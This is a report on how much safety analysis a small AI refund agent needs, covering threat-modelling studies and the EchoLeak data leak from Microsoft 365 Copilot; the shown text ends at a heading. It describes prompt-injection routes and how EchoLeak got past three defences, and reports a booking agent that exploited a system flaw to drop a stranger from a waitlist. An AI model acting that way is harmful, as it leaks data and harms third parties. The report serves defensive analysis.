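# How Much Safety Analysis Is Enough Before Deploying a Modest AI Agent

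## What a modest agent is and what makes an analysis proportionate

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database search, a payment or an outgoing email. Before releasing an agent, a team has to decide how long to spend looking for ways the agent could do harm. An afternoon may be too short to find the serious ones, and three months of analysis may cost more than the agent will ever earn. An analysis is proportionate when the effort put into it matches the risk it examines and what it can reveal.

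Nobody has settled what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A script that passes each support ticket through a model once and then files it arguably meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because a programmer fixed the steps in advance. Anthropic's stricter definition suits a safety analysis better, since much of the difficulty comes from steps that nobody wrote down beforehand.

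A modest agent has a narrow task, few tools and limited permissions, and it runs on a model that someone else trained. Most published documentation covers larger systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents and includes only general-purpose ones. Only four of them had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, so a three-person team will find few examples to copy.

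An agent with a modest task can still cause harm. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and it found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. Singapore's government launched the toolkit in October 2026 for companies that want to test their agents but do not know where to begin.

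### The refund agent

The example used throughout is an invented online shop whose AI agent answers support email. The agent reads incoming mail, looks up order records, sends replies and can refund up to $100 on an order. It passes requests for larger refunds, and complaints it cannot settle, to a member of staff. The shop pays a large AI company to use its model.

The agent's privileges are what its accounts, keys and tools technically allow it to read, change or send, regardless of its instructions. If the $100 limit were only a sentence in those instructions, and the agent's payment key could refund any amount, its privilege would be to refund any amount. In the example, the payment system itself rejects refunds over $100.

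The agent also reads mail from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in an email, web page or file as an instruction. A message might include a line to refund three other orders. Whether the agent follows it depends on the model, and the agent's privileges determine what happens if it does.

Worst-case exposure is the largest loss those privileges permit before someone stops the agent, including loss to outsiders. The refund agent's $100 limit applies to each order, so 200 wrong refunds between Friday evening and Monday morning would cost the shop $20,000. The agent can also send email and read order records, which hold names and home addresses. Together, these permissions create a way for one customer's address to reach another, though each looks harmless alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats missing such combinations as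 a general weakness of reviewing permissions one at a time.

Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. Reversibility is whether an action can be undone, how soon, and how much money or effort that takes. The shop may get some of its money back, but it cannot take back an address once it has been sent.

### Autonomy is a separate question

Autonomy is how far the agent decides and acts without a person's approval. It is different from privileges, though people often confuse the two. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency behind the starter kit, distinguishes them in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance for companies that deploy agents. In the framework, "action-space" is the range of actions an agent can take, which is determined by its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree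 to which the agent can decide how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Action-space is close enough to privileges that the two terms can refer to the same axis here.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish an agent's autonomy from its capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, but it is highly autonomous if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Another agent may have many tools but stop to ask its user what to do next. They argue that the developer chooses the level of autonomy and can choose a low one for a very capable agent. Their five levels are named for the user's role.

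| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request and carries out its own suggestions only after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks the user for preferences and expertise along the way |
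| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle, needs credentials or wants sign-off on a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop |

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which for the refund agent is the customer. But a customer who approves his own refund is no safeguard, so the levels only make sense here if "user" means the shop's staff. On that reading, the refund agent sits at level 4 because it works alone and calls in a person when a request goes over the limit or it can't resolve a complaint.

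IMDA illustrates its two axes with four versions of a software engineering agent. The same can be done for the shop.

| | Staff approve every action | Agent acts alone, staff handle exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads orders, sends email** | *Drafter*: proposes replies, and a person sends each one | *Replier*: answers questions about orders by itself |
| **Also refunds up to $100** | *Supervised refunder*: proposes replies and refunds, and a person releases each one | *Refund agent*: the recurring example |

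Moving to the right mostly changes how often a mistake gets through, and moving down changes how large the mistake can be. IMDA accordingly lists autonomy among the factors that affect likelihood, and the scope of an agent's actions among those that affect impact. The drafter is clearly safer than the refund agent, but the replier and the supervised refunder are harder to compare. The replier cannot move money, but it can email a customer's address to a stranger without anyone checking first. The supervised refunder can move money and send that email, but only with a person's approval.

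How much human approval reduces risk depends on how carefully the approver reviews each action. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers who have stopped paying attention, and they list it as an open problem. They also point out that if a level 4 agent needs just one easy approval to do what a level 5 agent does unaided, the two carry similar risks. If a staff member approves 300 refunds a day at a glance, the supervised refunder is in practice the same as the refund agent. An approval step has to work every time, while an agent without a refund tool can't issue refunds even if nobody is paying attention. This is a reason to start an analysis from privileges and treat autonomy as an adjustment.

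IMDA suggests human approval before irreversible actions, such as sending communications and making payments. Taken literally, this advice would have the refund agent ask permission for nearly everything it does, leaving the shop little reason to use it. A shop that wants the agent therefore needs safeguards other than constant approval.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) identify a different gap in the five levels, which describe the human's role well but give no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or how serious its errors would be. They propose grading capability first, as a ceiling, and then authorising some lower level of autonomy according to impact, reversibility and who will answer for the result. This distinction matters for small teams because the model inside the shop's agent may well be the same one that other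 customers use for long programming jobs. The agent is modest only because of the limits around it, and if one of them fails, it could do much more than the shop intended.

### Threat models, safety cases and risk tiers

Three tools help a team decide how much to check and record what it found.

A threat model is a structured account of what a system contains, what could go wrong and what the team will do about it. For the refund agent, it would list the mailbox, the order database and the payment key, then trace how a hostile email in the mailbox might reach the payment key.

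A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for issuing $100 refunds therefore does not cover $500 refunds.

A risk tier is a category that determines which checks a system must pass. Some tiers come from law and others from a scoring sheet. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and data sensitivity, and a single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers.

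### Suitable, necessary and balanced

None of these tools settles how much work is enough. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, is the most careful recent treatment of that question, though in a rather different setting. It considers when a regulator may require an AI company to run a particular evaluation. The article grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office and concerns the most advanced general-purpose models under EU law. Under that law, anything regulators require must be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced.

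An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues would judge this by four qualities: realistic conditions, sensitivity to real changes in performance, a specific link to the risk, and rigorous measurement. For the refund agent, a standard quiz on whether a chatbot gives offensive answers would lack the specific link to the risk, because the shop couldn't learn from any score whether a stranger's email can trigger a refund.

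An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation would give at least as much information with less burden. Burden includes the resources needed to build and run the evaluation and the disruption to the company's systems and users. If a twenty-minute check of the payment settings can establish that no refund above $100 can go through, then 500 simulated conversations to test the same limit are unnecessary, even if they are well designed.

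The remaining condition is balance, which means that the burden of an analysis must not clearly outweigh its benefit, given the current estimate of the risk and how confident people are in that estimate. Even the least burdensome way of reaching a given level of certainty can fail this condition. Balance also depends on the size of the company and on how far its constraints are self-inflicted, as a launch date that the team announced too early presumably would be.

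The three conditions can be shown on a graph with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. Each evaluation method traces a curve, because a larger sample or a more elaborate set-up increases both burden and effectiveness. Each point on a curve is a possible evaluation, and the frontier joins the points with the lowest burden for each level of effectiveness. Suitability rules out points below a minimum effectiveness, necessity rules out points off the frontier, and balancing means choosing one of the points that remain.

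Mougan and colleagues consider a case in which a criminal uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three tests of this ability. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the code segments that contain the planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which human security experts work, but requires several connected systems. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. Each test gives the most information for some level of burden, so none makes the others redundant. A regulator could therefore start with the cheap test and move up if the result is inconclusive, if the model scores too high for the test to measure its ability, or if there are signs of higher risk. Testing stops once the evaluators have enough confidence in their estimate. Mougan and colleagues call the decision about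 how much confidence is enough a "scientifically grounded normative judgment", and say that methods for weighing information against burden do not exist yet.

Applying this to a shop's email agent is an imperfect analogy. In the EU case, a regulator weighs a burden that falls on somebody else. The shop's team weighs its own burden against harm that falls partly on customers, who have no say in the decision, so it has a standing reason to find further analysis excessive. The allowance for size also fits poorly. A small team can do less analysis, but a leaked address does the same damage whatever the shop's size. The graph still carries over, as does the habit of starting with low-effort analysis and escalating.

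### When a cheap check may clear a system

Screening is a quick first check that decides whether a system needs a fuller analysis. HonestCyberEval suits this purpose because it gives the model more help than it would get in the real world. A model that cannot exploit a flaw after being shown the faulty code is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided, so failure is good evidence of low risk. Success is only a weak sign of danger, because the model did not have to find the faulty code itself.

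A team copying this procedure could easily mistake a passed test for proof that the agent is safe. Suppose the shop's team writes ten hostile emails, the agent ignores all ten, and the team ships it. Those emails are probably cruder than what a determined attacker would send, so the result is only weak evidence that the agent would resist such an attacker. A failure would have been more informative, because falling for even one email would have shown that the agent was vulnerable.

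A check that can clear the agent has to give the attacker every advantage. The team assumes that the model obeys any hostile email it receives, then works out what its privileges would still let it do. If the worst it could do is send out the shop's opening hours, the team can stop there. The refund agent could refund $100 an order, with no limit on the number of orders, and disclose customers' addresses, so the team goes on to a fuller analysis. This check might take an hour, and its result does not depend on how well the model behaves.

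In general, a quick check should be used to clear a system only if it rarely misses a real danger. Overall accuracy is the wrong way to judge such a check, as a hypothetical example shows. In a group of 1,000 agents, 100 are dangerous, and two checks are available.

| | Cautious check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous agents cleared (misses) | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless agents flagged (false alarms) | 270 | 45 |
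| Correct verdicts | 725 | 905 |
| Agents sent on for full analysis | 365 | 95 |
| Dangerous share of the cleared agents | 0.8% | 5.5% |

If *p* is the share of dangerous agents, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the dangerous share of the cleared agents is *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)). The lenient check is right far more often than the cautious one and creates about a quarter as much work. But it is nearly useless for clearing agents, because a clean result only lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 5.5%. The cautious check requires 270 more full analyses and stops 45 more dangerous releases, or six extra analyses for each. At two days per analysis, that is twelve days of work for each additional dangerous release stopped. That much work is justified to prevent a leak of a customer database, but not to prevent a wrong answer about opening hours.

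A false alarm is also more likely to be corrected than a miss, because it leads to a fuller analysis, which takes some time but reveals the mistake. A miss ends the analysis, so a customer may well be the first to find the problem.

Liu and colleagues accept this tradeoff in designing their tiers. They argue that no number of low scores should offset one high score, and they are willing to look too restrictive. Of the seven typical kinds of agent they use as examples, four land in the top tier, three in the middle and none at the bottom. Even an assistant that answers common questions doesn't qualify for the bottom tier, so the screen saves no work for any of the seven.

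A strict rule can also give the wrong result if a score is wrong. Liu and colleagues' typical transaction agent, a category that covers purchasing and payments, gets the lowest score for authority to act, which their rubric reserves for systems that only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions should earn a 3, and that change alone would move the category from the middle tier to the top. The refund agent would land in the middle tier as a transaction agent but in the top tier as a customer service agent that resolves tickets independently, which is another of their examples. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and a team in a hurry may be tempted to choose the category that puts its agent in the lower tier.

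Clearance also expires after a re-review trigger, which is a change, such as a new tool, model or data source, that invalidates the earlier analysis. Feng and colleagues propose a certificate of an agent's maximum autonomy that the developer would have to renew after a change to the agent's tools or surroundings, with a faster route for minor updates. If the refund agent gets a new model, its privileges stay the same, so the team can confirm its worst-case estimate in minutes, but it has to rerun every test of the agent's behaviour. Raising the refund limit to $500 makes the worst case five times as large without changing how the model behaves.

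## Threat-modelling experiments: what analysts miss in limited time

If a quick check doesn't clear an agent, the team has to look for specific ways it could go wrong and decide when to stop. Researchers have measured how much analysts find in a few hours of this work, mostly with STRIDE, a threat-modelling method that Microsoft developed for ordinary software. The analysts missed a lot of threats, but the evidence on whether more time would have helped is much weaker.

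### How STRIDE works

The analyst begins with a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system. It has four kinds of element: external entities (people and organisations outside the system), processes (running software), data stores, and the data flows between them. Many analysts also draw trust boundaries, which separate parts of the system that have different privileges. The analyst also writes down security assumptions, such as whether an attacker could read the traffic between two servers.

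A diagram of the refund agent might have 15 elements. The customer, the shop's staff and the AI company that runs the model are external entities. The agent and the payment system are processes, and the mailbox and the order database are data stores. Eight data flows connect them: customers' emails to the mailbox, emails from the mailbox to the agent, order records to the agent, the agent's requests to the AI company, the company's responses, refund requests to the payment system, replies to customers, and difficult cases to the staff.

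Next, the analyst matches each element with the categories of threat that apply to it. The initials of the six categories spell STRIDE.

| Category | What happens | Example for the refund agent | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone impersonates a user or program | A stranger writes in as a customer and asks for her refund | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Someone alters data or software without permission | Someone marks a delivered order as lost, so that a refund looks due | Processes, data stores, data flows |
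| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | A customer denies asking for a refund, and the shop has no record | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | Private information reaches the wrong person | The agent emails one customer's address to another | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable | Thousands of junk emails stop the agent from answering customers | Processes, data stores, data flows |
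| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access that they should not have | A hostile email gets the agent to use its payment key for the sender | Processes |

The matching produces 48 pairs for the refund agent: two for each external entity, six for each process, and three for each data store and data flow. For each pair, the analyst works through a tree of standard threats and keeps those that could happen under the written assumptions. Finally, the analyst writes up each threat kept, often as a short account of how an attacker would proceed.

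Prompt injection has no category of its own. The table lists it under elevation of privilege, but an analyst could equally put it under tampering. An analyst who relies on the standard trees may not think of it at all, because Microsoft published them long before language models had access to email.

### What the students overlooked

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) reported the first measurements of STRIDE's effectiveness and the effort it takes, based on 57 students in the last year of a master's degree in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers, which had no security controls yet. The students attended three lectures of two and a half hours each, whereas most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had at most two hours of training.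 They started the analysis in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish.

The average team spent 25 person-hours and found 21 valid threats. That is 1.8 valid threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 per hour including write-up time. On average, 19% of a team's reported threats were wrong, and the team missed 64% of the threats that applied. In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Of the threats they reported, 24% were wrong, and they missed 69% of those that applied.

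The averages hide large differences between teams. One team found 53 of its 55 applicable threats, and another found 8 of 60. The best team had five members and the smallest diagram, with only seven elements, but across all ten teams Scandariato and colleagues found no link between diagram size and the number of valid threats.

Most of the students seem not to have realised how much they were missing. They rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and learned the extent of their omissions only when the teachers discussed the results with them at the final exams.

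The 64% comes from comparing the students' work with a checklist, so it is related to how safe the system would have been but doesn't measure it directly. Two of the researchers went through Microsoft's catalogue of threats and decided which ones applied to the newspaper system. They counted a threat as overlooked if a team gave no example of it anywhere. Each threat counted equally, however serious, so a team could miss two-thirds of the list and still find everything that mattered. A team could also do well on the list but miss a serious threat that the catalogue doesn't contain.

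Without shortcuts such as treating similar elements as one, the average diagram yielded 214 possible threats. At the students' pace, a single analyst would have needed up to 7 working days to cover the smallest diagram fully and up to 26 to cover the largest. The average diagram had 14 elements, about as many as the refund agent's, and would have taken 15 working days by the same calculation. Three weeks of work seems disproportionate for an agent that refunds up to $100 at a time, so the shop's team will leave things out, intentionally or not.

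Choosing a different version of STRIDE doesn't obviously help. The newspaper teams went through the diagram element by element. In another variant, analysts go through the interactions instead, such as the agent sending a refund request to the payment system. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison of the two that had involved 110 students in teams of three to five. In the replication, 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, analysed a home-monitoring system.

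| Average per team | Original, by element | Original, by interaction | Replication, by element | Replication, by interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Hours | 3.5 | 3.95 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Valid threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Share of reported threats that were valid | 62% | 58% | 40% | 43% |

Working by element came out slightly ahead in the original experiment and slightly behind in the replication, and neither found a significant difference in speed or accuracy. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, but could not establish that. They did not measure overlooked threats. They write that the original experiment found a significant difference in the number overlooked, but Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) write in *Finding Security Threats That Matter* that it did not. Results varied far more between pairs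 than between variants. Two of the 22 pairs found no valid threats, and the most successful found ten.

### Whether more time would have helped

The experiments show that short analyses miss threats, but they don't show whether these students would have missed fewer with more time.

The limited evidence gives little reason to think that analysts find more threats when they spend more time. Among the ten newspaper teams, Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of valid threats it found. The third-year teams spent almost three times as long, 74 hours on average, and overlooked slightly more. In the replication, the pair with the longest recorded time, five and a half hours, found 3 valid threats, while the pair with the shortest, 55 minutes, found 10, along with 30 wrong ones.

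Extra time may still be useful despite these results. With only ten teams, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. The teams also chose how long to work. If weak teams needed longer and strong ones finished early, the figures would not show the benefit of extra time. The third-year teams also drew diagrams more than three times as large as their predecessors' and analysed a more complicated system.

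One comparison suggests that more time helps. Teams in the original experiment on the two variants had about four hours and found more than twice as many valid threats as the pairs in the replication, who had about two. But the original teams also had more members, so the extra time may not be the reason. Testing the effect of time would require randomly assigning similar teams to, say, two or eight hours on the same system, and none of these studies did that.

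Professionals have no better rule for when to stop. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations and found generally no strict criteria for finishing. A session usually ends when nobody can think of new threats or when the group has covered every element. Running out of ideas is poor evidence of completeness, given how comfortable the students were with their results. One interviewee thought developers could manage by themselves after seeing the method once, except for a "last 5%" that only security experts notice. That figure was an impression, while the students' 64% was a count against a catalogue, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

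### Ranking the risks first

A team that can't find every threat should at least try to find the important ones. In ordinary STRIDE, the analyst lists threats first and ranks them afterwards. Tuma and colleagues compared it with a variant called eSTRIDE, in which analysts set priorities first. The analysts list what is worth protecting and decide how important it is to keep each item secret, intact or available. They then trace the most important items through the diagram from start to finish and consider only threats to those priorities. They skip elements that they assume existing safeguards already protect.

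Seven professionals from the automotive industry took part, in one team of three and one of four. They analysed an app that drivers and mechanics use to update the software in a vehicle's control units. After three hours of training, each team had up to six hours for the analysis.

The STRIDE team listed 27 threats, of which 12 were valid and 15 were too vague to judge, such as one that read in part "The phone can be hacked". The eSTRIDE team listed 13, all valid. The eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the STRIDE team found. The STRIDE team sometimes looked in the right place for a serious threat but missed it and moved on, with a note such as "Repudiation is not a problem." It also finished about an hour early, so lack of time can't explain what it missed.

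Two teams are a very small sample. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member, a trainee, and some of the researchers had helped to develop eSTRIDE. A later version of the study, *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), added a second industrial case and reported the same pattern. Analysts using eSTRIDE found as many threats in the same time, but twice as many high-priority ones. The evidence is still thin, but ranking first takes little effort, and the threats it misses are mostly of medium and low priority.

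Neither professional team in the experiment reported a plainly wrong threat, whereas 19% to 60% of the students' threats were plainly wrong. Experience seems to reduce false alarms a good deal. The STRIDE team still missed half of the high-priority threats that the other team found, so experience did not prevent omissions.

For the refund agent, ranking first means starting with the payment key and the customers' addresses. The team would follow an address from the order database to the agent, then to the AI company and out in a reply, and ask at each point who could divert it. The team can leave junk email until the afternoon or skip it entirely.

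### Estimating what two people missed

The two automotive teams had six valid threats in common, so together they found 19, although neither found more than 13. A second independent list added about half as much again to either team's result. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way:

*estimated total = (first list × second list) / threats on both lists*

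Here the formula gives 12 × 13 / 6 = 26 valid threats, of which about seven were on neither list. It assumes that the lists are independent and that every threat is equally easy to find. Two people tend to notice the same obvious threats, which makes the estimate too low. The automotive teams used different methods, which may have raised the estimate.

Two people at the shop could each spend an hour independently listing threats to the refund agent. If one lists eight valid threats and the other lists six, with four in common, the estimated total is 12 and they have found 10. If only two are in common, the estimated total is 24 and they have found half. The estimate is crude with numbers this small, but using it is still better than stopping when nobody has more ideas, because a small overlap suggests that they have missed many threats, which neither person could tell from their own list.

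### Assumptions that remove threats

An analyst can also finish early by assuming that whole groups of threats cannot happen. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 written assumptions from 96 threat models of the same system, an online service that generates and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Students wrote 91 of the models and experts wrote five, in sessions limited to two and a half hours.

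Among the students' assumptions, 58% excluded threats from the analysis, compared with 74% of the experts'. One of these was "Encryption keys are stored safely", which rules out every attack that begins with a stolen key. Most of the rest explained why a threat was real or how much priority it deserved. Van Landuyt and Joosen acknowledge that the time limit may have encouraged exclusions, but argue that companies work under similar pressure.

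Suppose the shop's team writes that the AI company and the connection to it are secure. This removes the two pairs for the company and the six for the data flows to and from it, which together make up 8 of the 48 pairs, or a sixth of the analysis. The assumption may be reasonable, but anyone who reads the finished list of threats later can't tell whether the team examined those eight pairs and found nothing or skipped them.

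The analysts stated how an assumption affected their analysis in only 30% of cases. Van Landuyt and Joosen had to infer the effect of the others, and for 14 assumptions they could not. They called an assumption implausible only when it was obviously so, which applied to just 39 of the students' 602 assumptions and one of the experts' 38. But 23 of the 91 students had made at least one implausible assumption, and a single one can hide a real threat. One student assumed that delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, but the reports showed who had received and read a document. The researchers did not measure how many real threats the analysts had excluded through their assumptions.

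For the refund agent, the dangerous assumption would be something like "emails in the support mailbox come from customers". This sounds harmless and is usually true. But a team that accepts it will not ask what happens when a stranger writes to the agent, and so will not consider prompt injection.

Assumptions also go out of date. The practitioners Verreydt and colleagues interviewed agreed that threat models need regular reassessment, but their organisations rarely revisited them and usually worked from old system documentation. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording both the condition and the threats it excludes. The shop's team could write, "The payment system rejects refunds over $100, so we did not examine larger refunds." Someone can then test the condition, and if the shop later raises the limit, the team knows which threats to examine. A later reader would learn much less from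 "refunds are limited."

### Threat modelling with language models

A language model can list threats in minutes, which would let a short analysis cover more if the list were good. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested this on two applications that programmers had deliberately built with security flaws, so they could check the results against flaws known to be real rather than a list of threats drawn up by experts. They gave the applications' design diagrams and descriptions to ThreMoLIA, their own tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and to Microsoft's older Threat Modeling Tool. An expert then checked how many of the 70 known flaws each tool's threats covered.

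ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 flaws, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. The gap was widest for the application most like the refund agent, a mock bank with AI customer support. At its best, ThreMoLIA covered all ten of that application's flaws, while Microsoft's tool covered none.

That is a warning to any team that plans to use a conventional checklist on an AI agent. It is less clear that the result is due to the language model, because ThreMoLIA also draws on published lists of AI-specific threats, including one for applications built on language models by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Adamov and colleagues did not test how well a person would have done with the same lists.

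Their measure also favours long lists, because it does not penalise threats that match no known flaw. A tool that listed every conceivable threat would score 100% but leave the shop's team with weeks of sorting. Adamov and colleagues did not measure how long an analyst would need to review the results.

On the mock bank, which had 63 flaws, one ThreMoLIA configuration covered 54 and another, with more documentation, covered 52. Together they covered 58, so both covered 48 of the same flaws. From these counts, the overlap formula estimates a total of 58.5 flaws, which suggests that the two configurations missed almost nothing, but they missed five. Two runs of one model tend to miss the same flaws, so a second run is a poor substitute for a second person.

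Other researchers have tested models on the narrower task of sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reported a best accuracy of 72%, though much stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for the researchers to call them reliable. These results have limited importance for a small team, because a model that correctly warns that a hostile email could trigger a refund does little harm by putting the warning in the wrong category.

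In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used three threat-modelling methods adapted for AI to analyse a system at a small German company. The system reads customers' emails and attachments with the help of a language model and writes market reports for them, so it is probably the closest match to the refund agent in this literature. Its diagram has 46 elements, about three times as many as the refund agent's.

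Analysts found some AI-related threats with each method, but which ones they found varied considerably by method. All three methods gave limited support for risks that come with software from outside suppliers and risks that arise from how people use the system. The refund agent has both kinds of risk, since the shop rents its model from another company and relies on staff to handle whatever the agent passes on. The study covered only the parts of the system that used AI and the data flows around them, so the results don't cover threats elsewhere in the system.

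### Harm without an attacker

STRIDE's categories all describe what an attacker might want to do. An agent can also cause harm when nobody attacks it, as when the gym-booking agent removed a stranger from a waitlist. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is better suited to such cases. Safety engineers use it for systems such as aircraft and medical devices.

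STPA has four steps. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe, and then they work out how each unsafe command could come about. For the refund agent, one command is "issue a refund", and the analysts would consider four ways for it to go wrong:

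- The agent does not issue a refund that the customer is owed.
- It issues a refund that nobody is owed.
- It issues a refund at the wrong time, for example before the customer has returned the goods.
- It carries on issuing refunds after staff have told it to stop, or breaks off halfway through a batch.

None of these requires an attacker. The last one also raises the question of whether staff can stop the agent and how they would know it had stopped, which a STRIDE session could easily miss.

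STPA's developers say that it finds software-related problems that traditional methods tend to miss, a claim repeated in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that carries out STPA with a language model, and then applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included a report being emailed while it still has unresolved errors, and a doctored system description steering the whole analysis. The second hazard is also relevant to any team that asks a language model to find threats.

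*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes cost as the main limit on the use of STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that someone who already works in system safety would need a few weeks to learn the method. The paper recommends that AI companies start with a narrow trial and compare the results with their current methods. Nobody seems to have published the comparison that would help a small team most, which would apply STPA and a brief STRIDE session to the same AI agent and record how many hours each took and what each missed.

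A few weeks of training would be excessive for the shop. But the refund agent has only three kinds of action that matter: refunding, replying and passing a case to staff. The team could check each one for the four kinds of failure in about an hour, although there is no evidence yet on how much this shortened version would catch.

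## EchoLeak: how a read-only assistant exposed company data

The refund agent's replies could leak company data, although sending a reply looks safer than issuing a refund because no money moves. Even an assistant that can't send email can leak a company's files. In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

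### What Copilot could read and how data could leave

Copilot is an AI assistant inside Microsoft's office programs. It summarises documents, helps draft email and answers questions about a company's own information. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, reports that more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024. Copilot could read an employee's email and any file the employee could open. Outsiders had no access to Copilot, but they could email the employee.

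When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant emails and documents and adds them to the text that the model reads. A stranger's email can therefore end up next to a confidential contract. The model receives everything as one continuous text and can't reliably tell its user's instructions from material it should only read. This makes prompt injection possible. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's text as a command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by enforcing a strict format on input, which isn't possible with ordinary language.

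Copilot could not send anything to an attacker itself, but the window that displayed its answers loaded some web content automatically, and a request for web content can carry text. A hostile email could lead Copilot to put confidential details into such a request. The window then sent the request outside the company when it displayed the answer, without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had anticipated much of this, but Aim Labs found a way past all three of its defenses: a filter to catch hostile instructions in email, another to remove outside links from answers, and a limit on the sites the window could load content from.

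Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* lists the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

EchoLeak has no known victims. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, and it was probably the only party that could check. Employees would have noticed little, because a successful attack would have looked like a broken link or image. The flaw may have existed for some time before Aim Labs found it, and Microsoft then took about four months to finish the fix. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in everyday use, but the only people known to have done this are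 the researchers who reported the flaw.

### Why a quick review would have passed it

In the setting that Aim Labs studied, Copilot could not change files, delete them or send email by itself. A reviewer who had ten minutes and checked for those abilities would probably conclude that the worst outcome is a bad summary and rate the assistant low-risk.

These questions are about damage to the company's data, but a leak doesn't change or delete anything. The reviewer would also have assumed that the process ended when the answer appeared on the screen, though the window was making outside connections. There is no sign that Microsoft reviewed Copilot this way, and its three safeguards suggest it took leaks seriously. A small team with less experience could easily make this mistake.

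A longer analysis can miss the same route. In a STRIDE session, the analysts would have considered this leak only if someone had drawn an arrow from the answer window to the web. The privilege check described earlier, which assumes that the model obeys every hostile email, also depends on a complete list of the ways data or money can get out. For the refund agent, the obvious ones are replies and refunds, and a less obvious one is the note it writes when it passes a complaint to staff. If the staff's screen loads images from the web, that note could leak an address in much the same way.

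### Two rules for spotting the pattern

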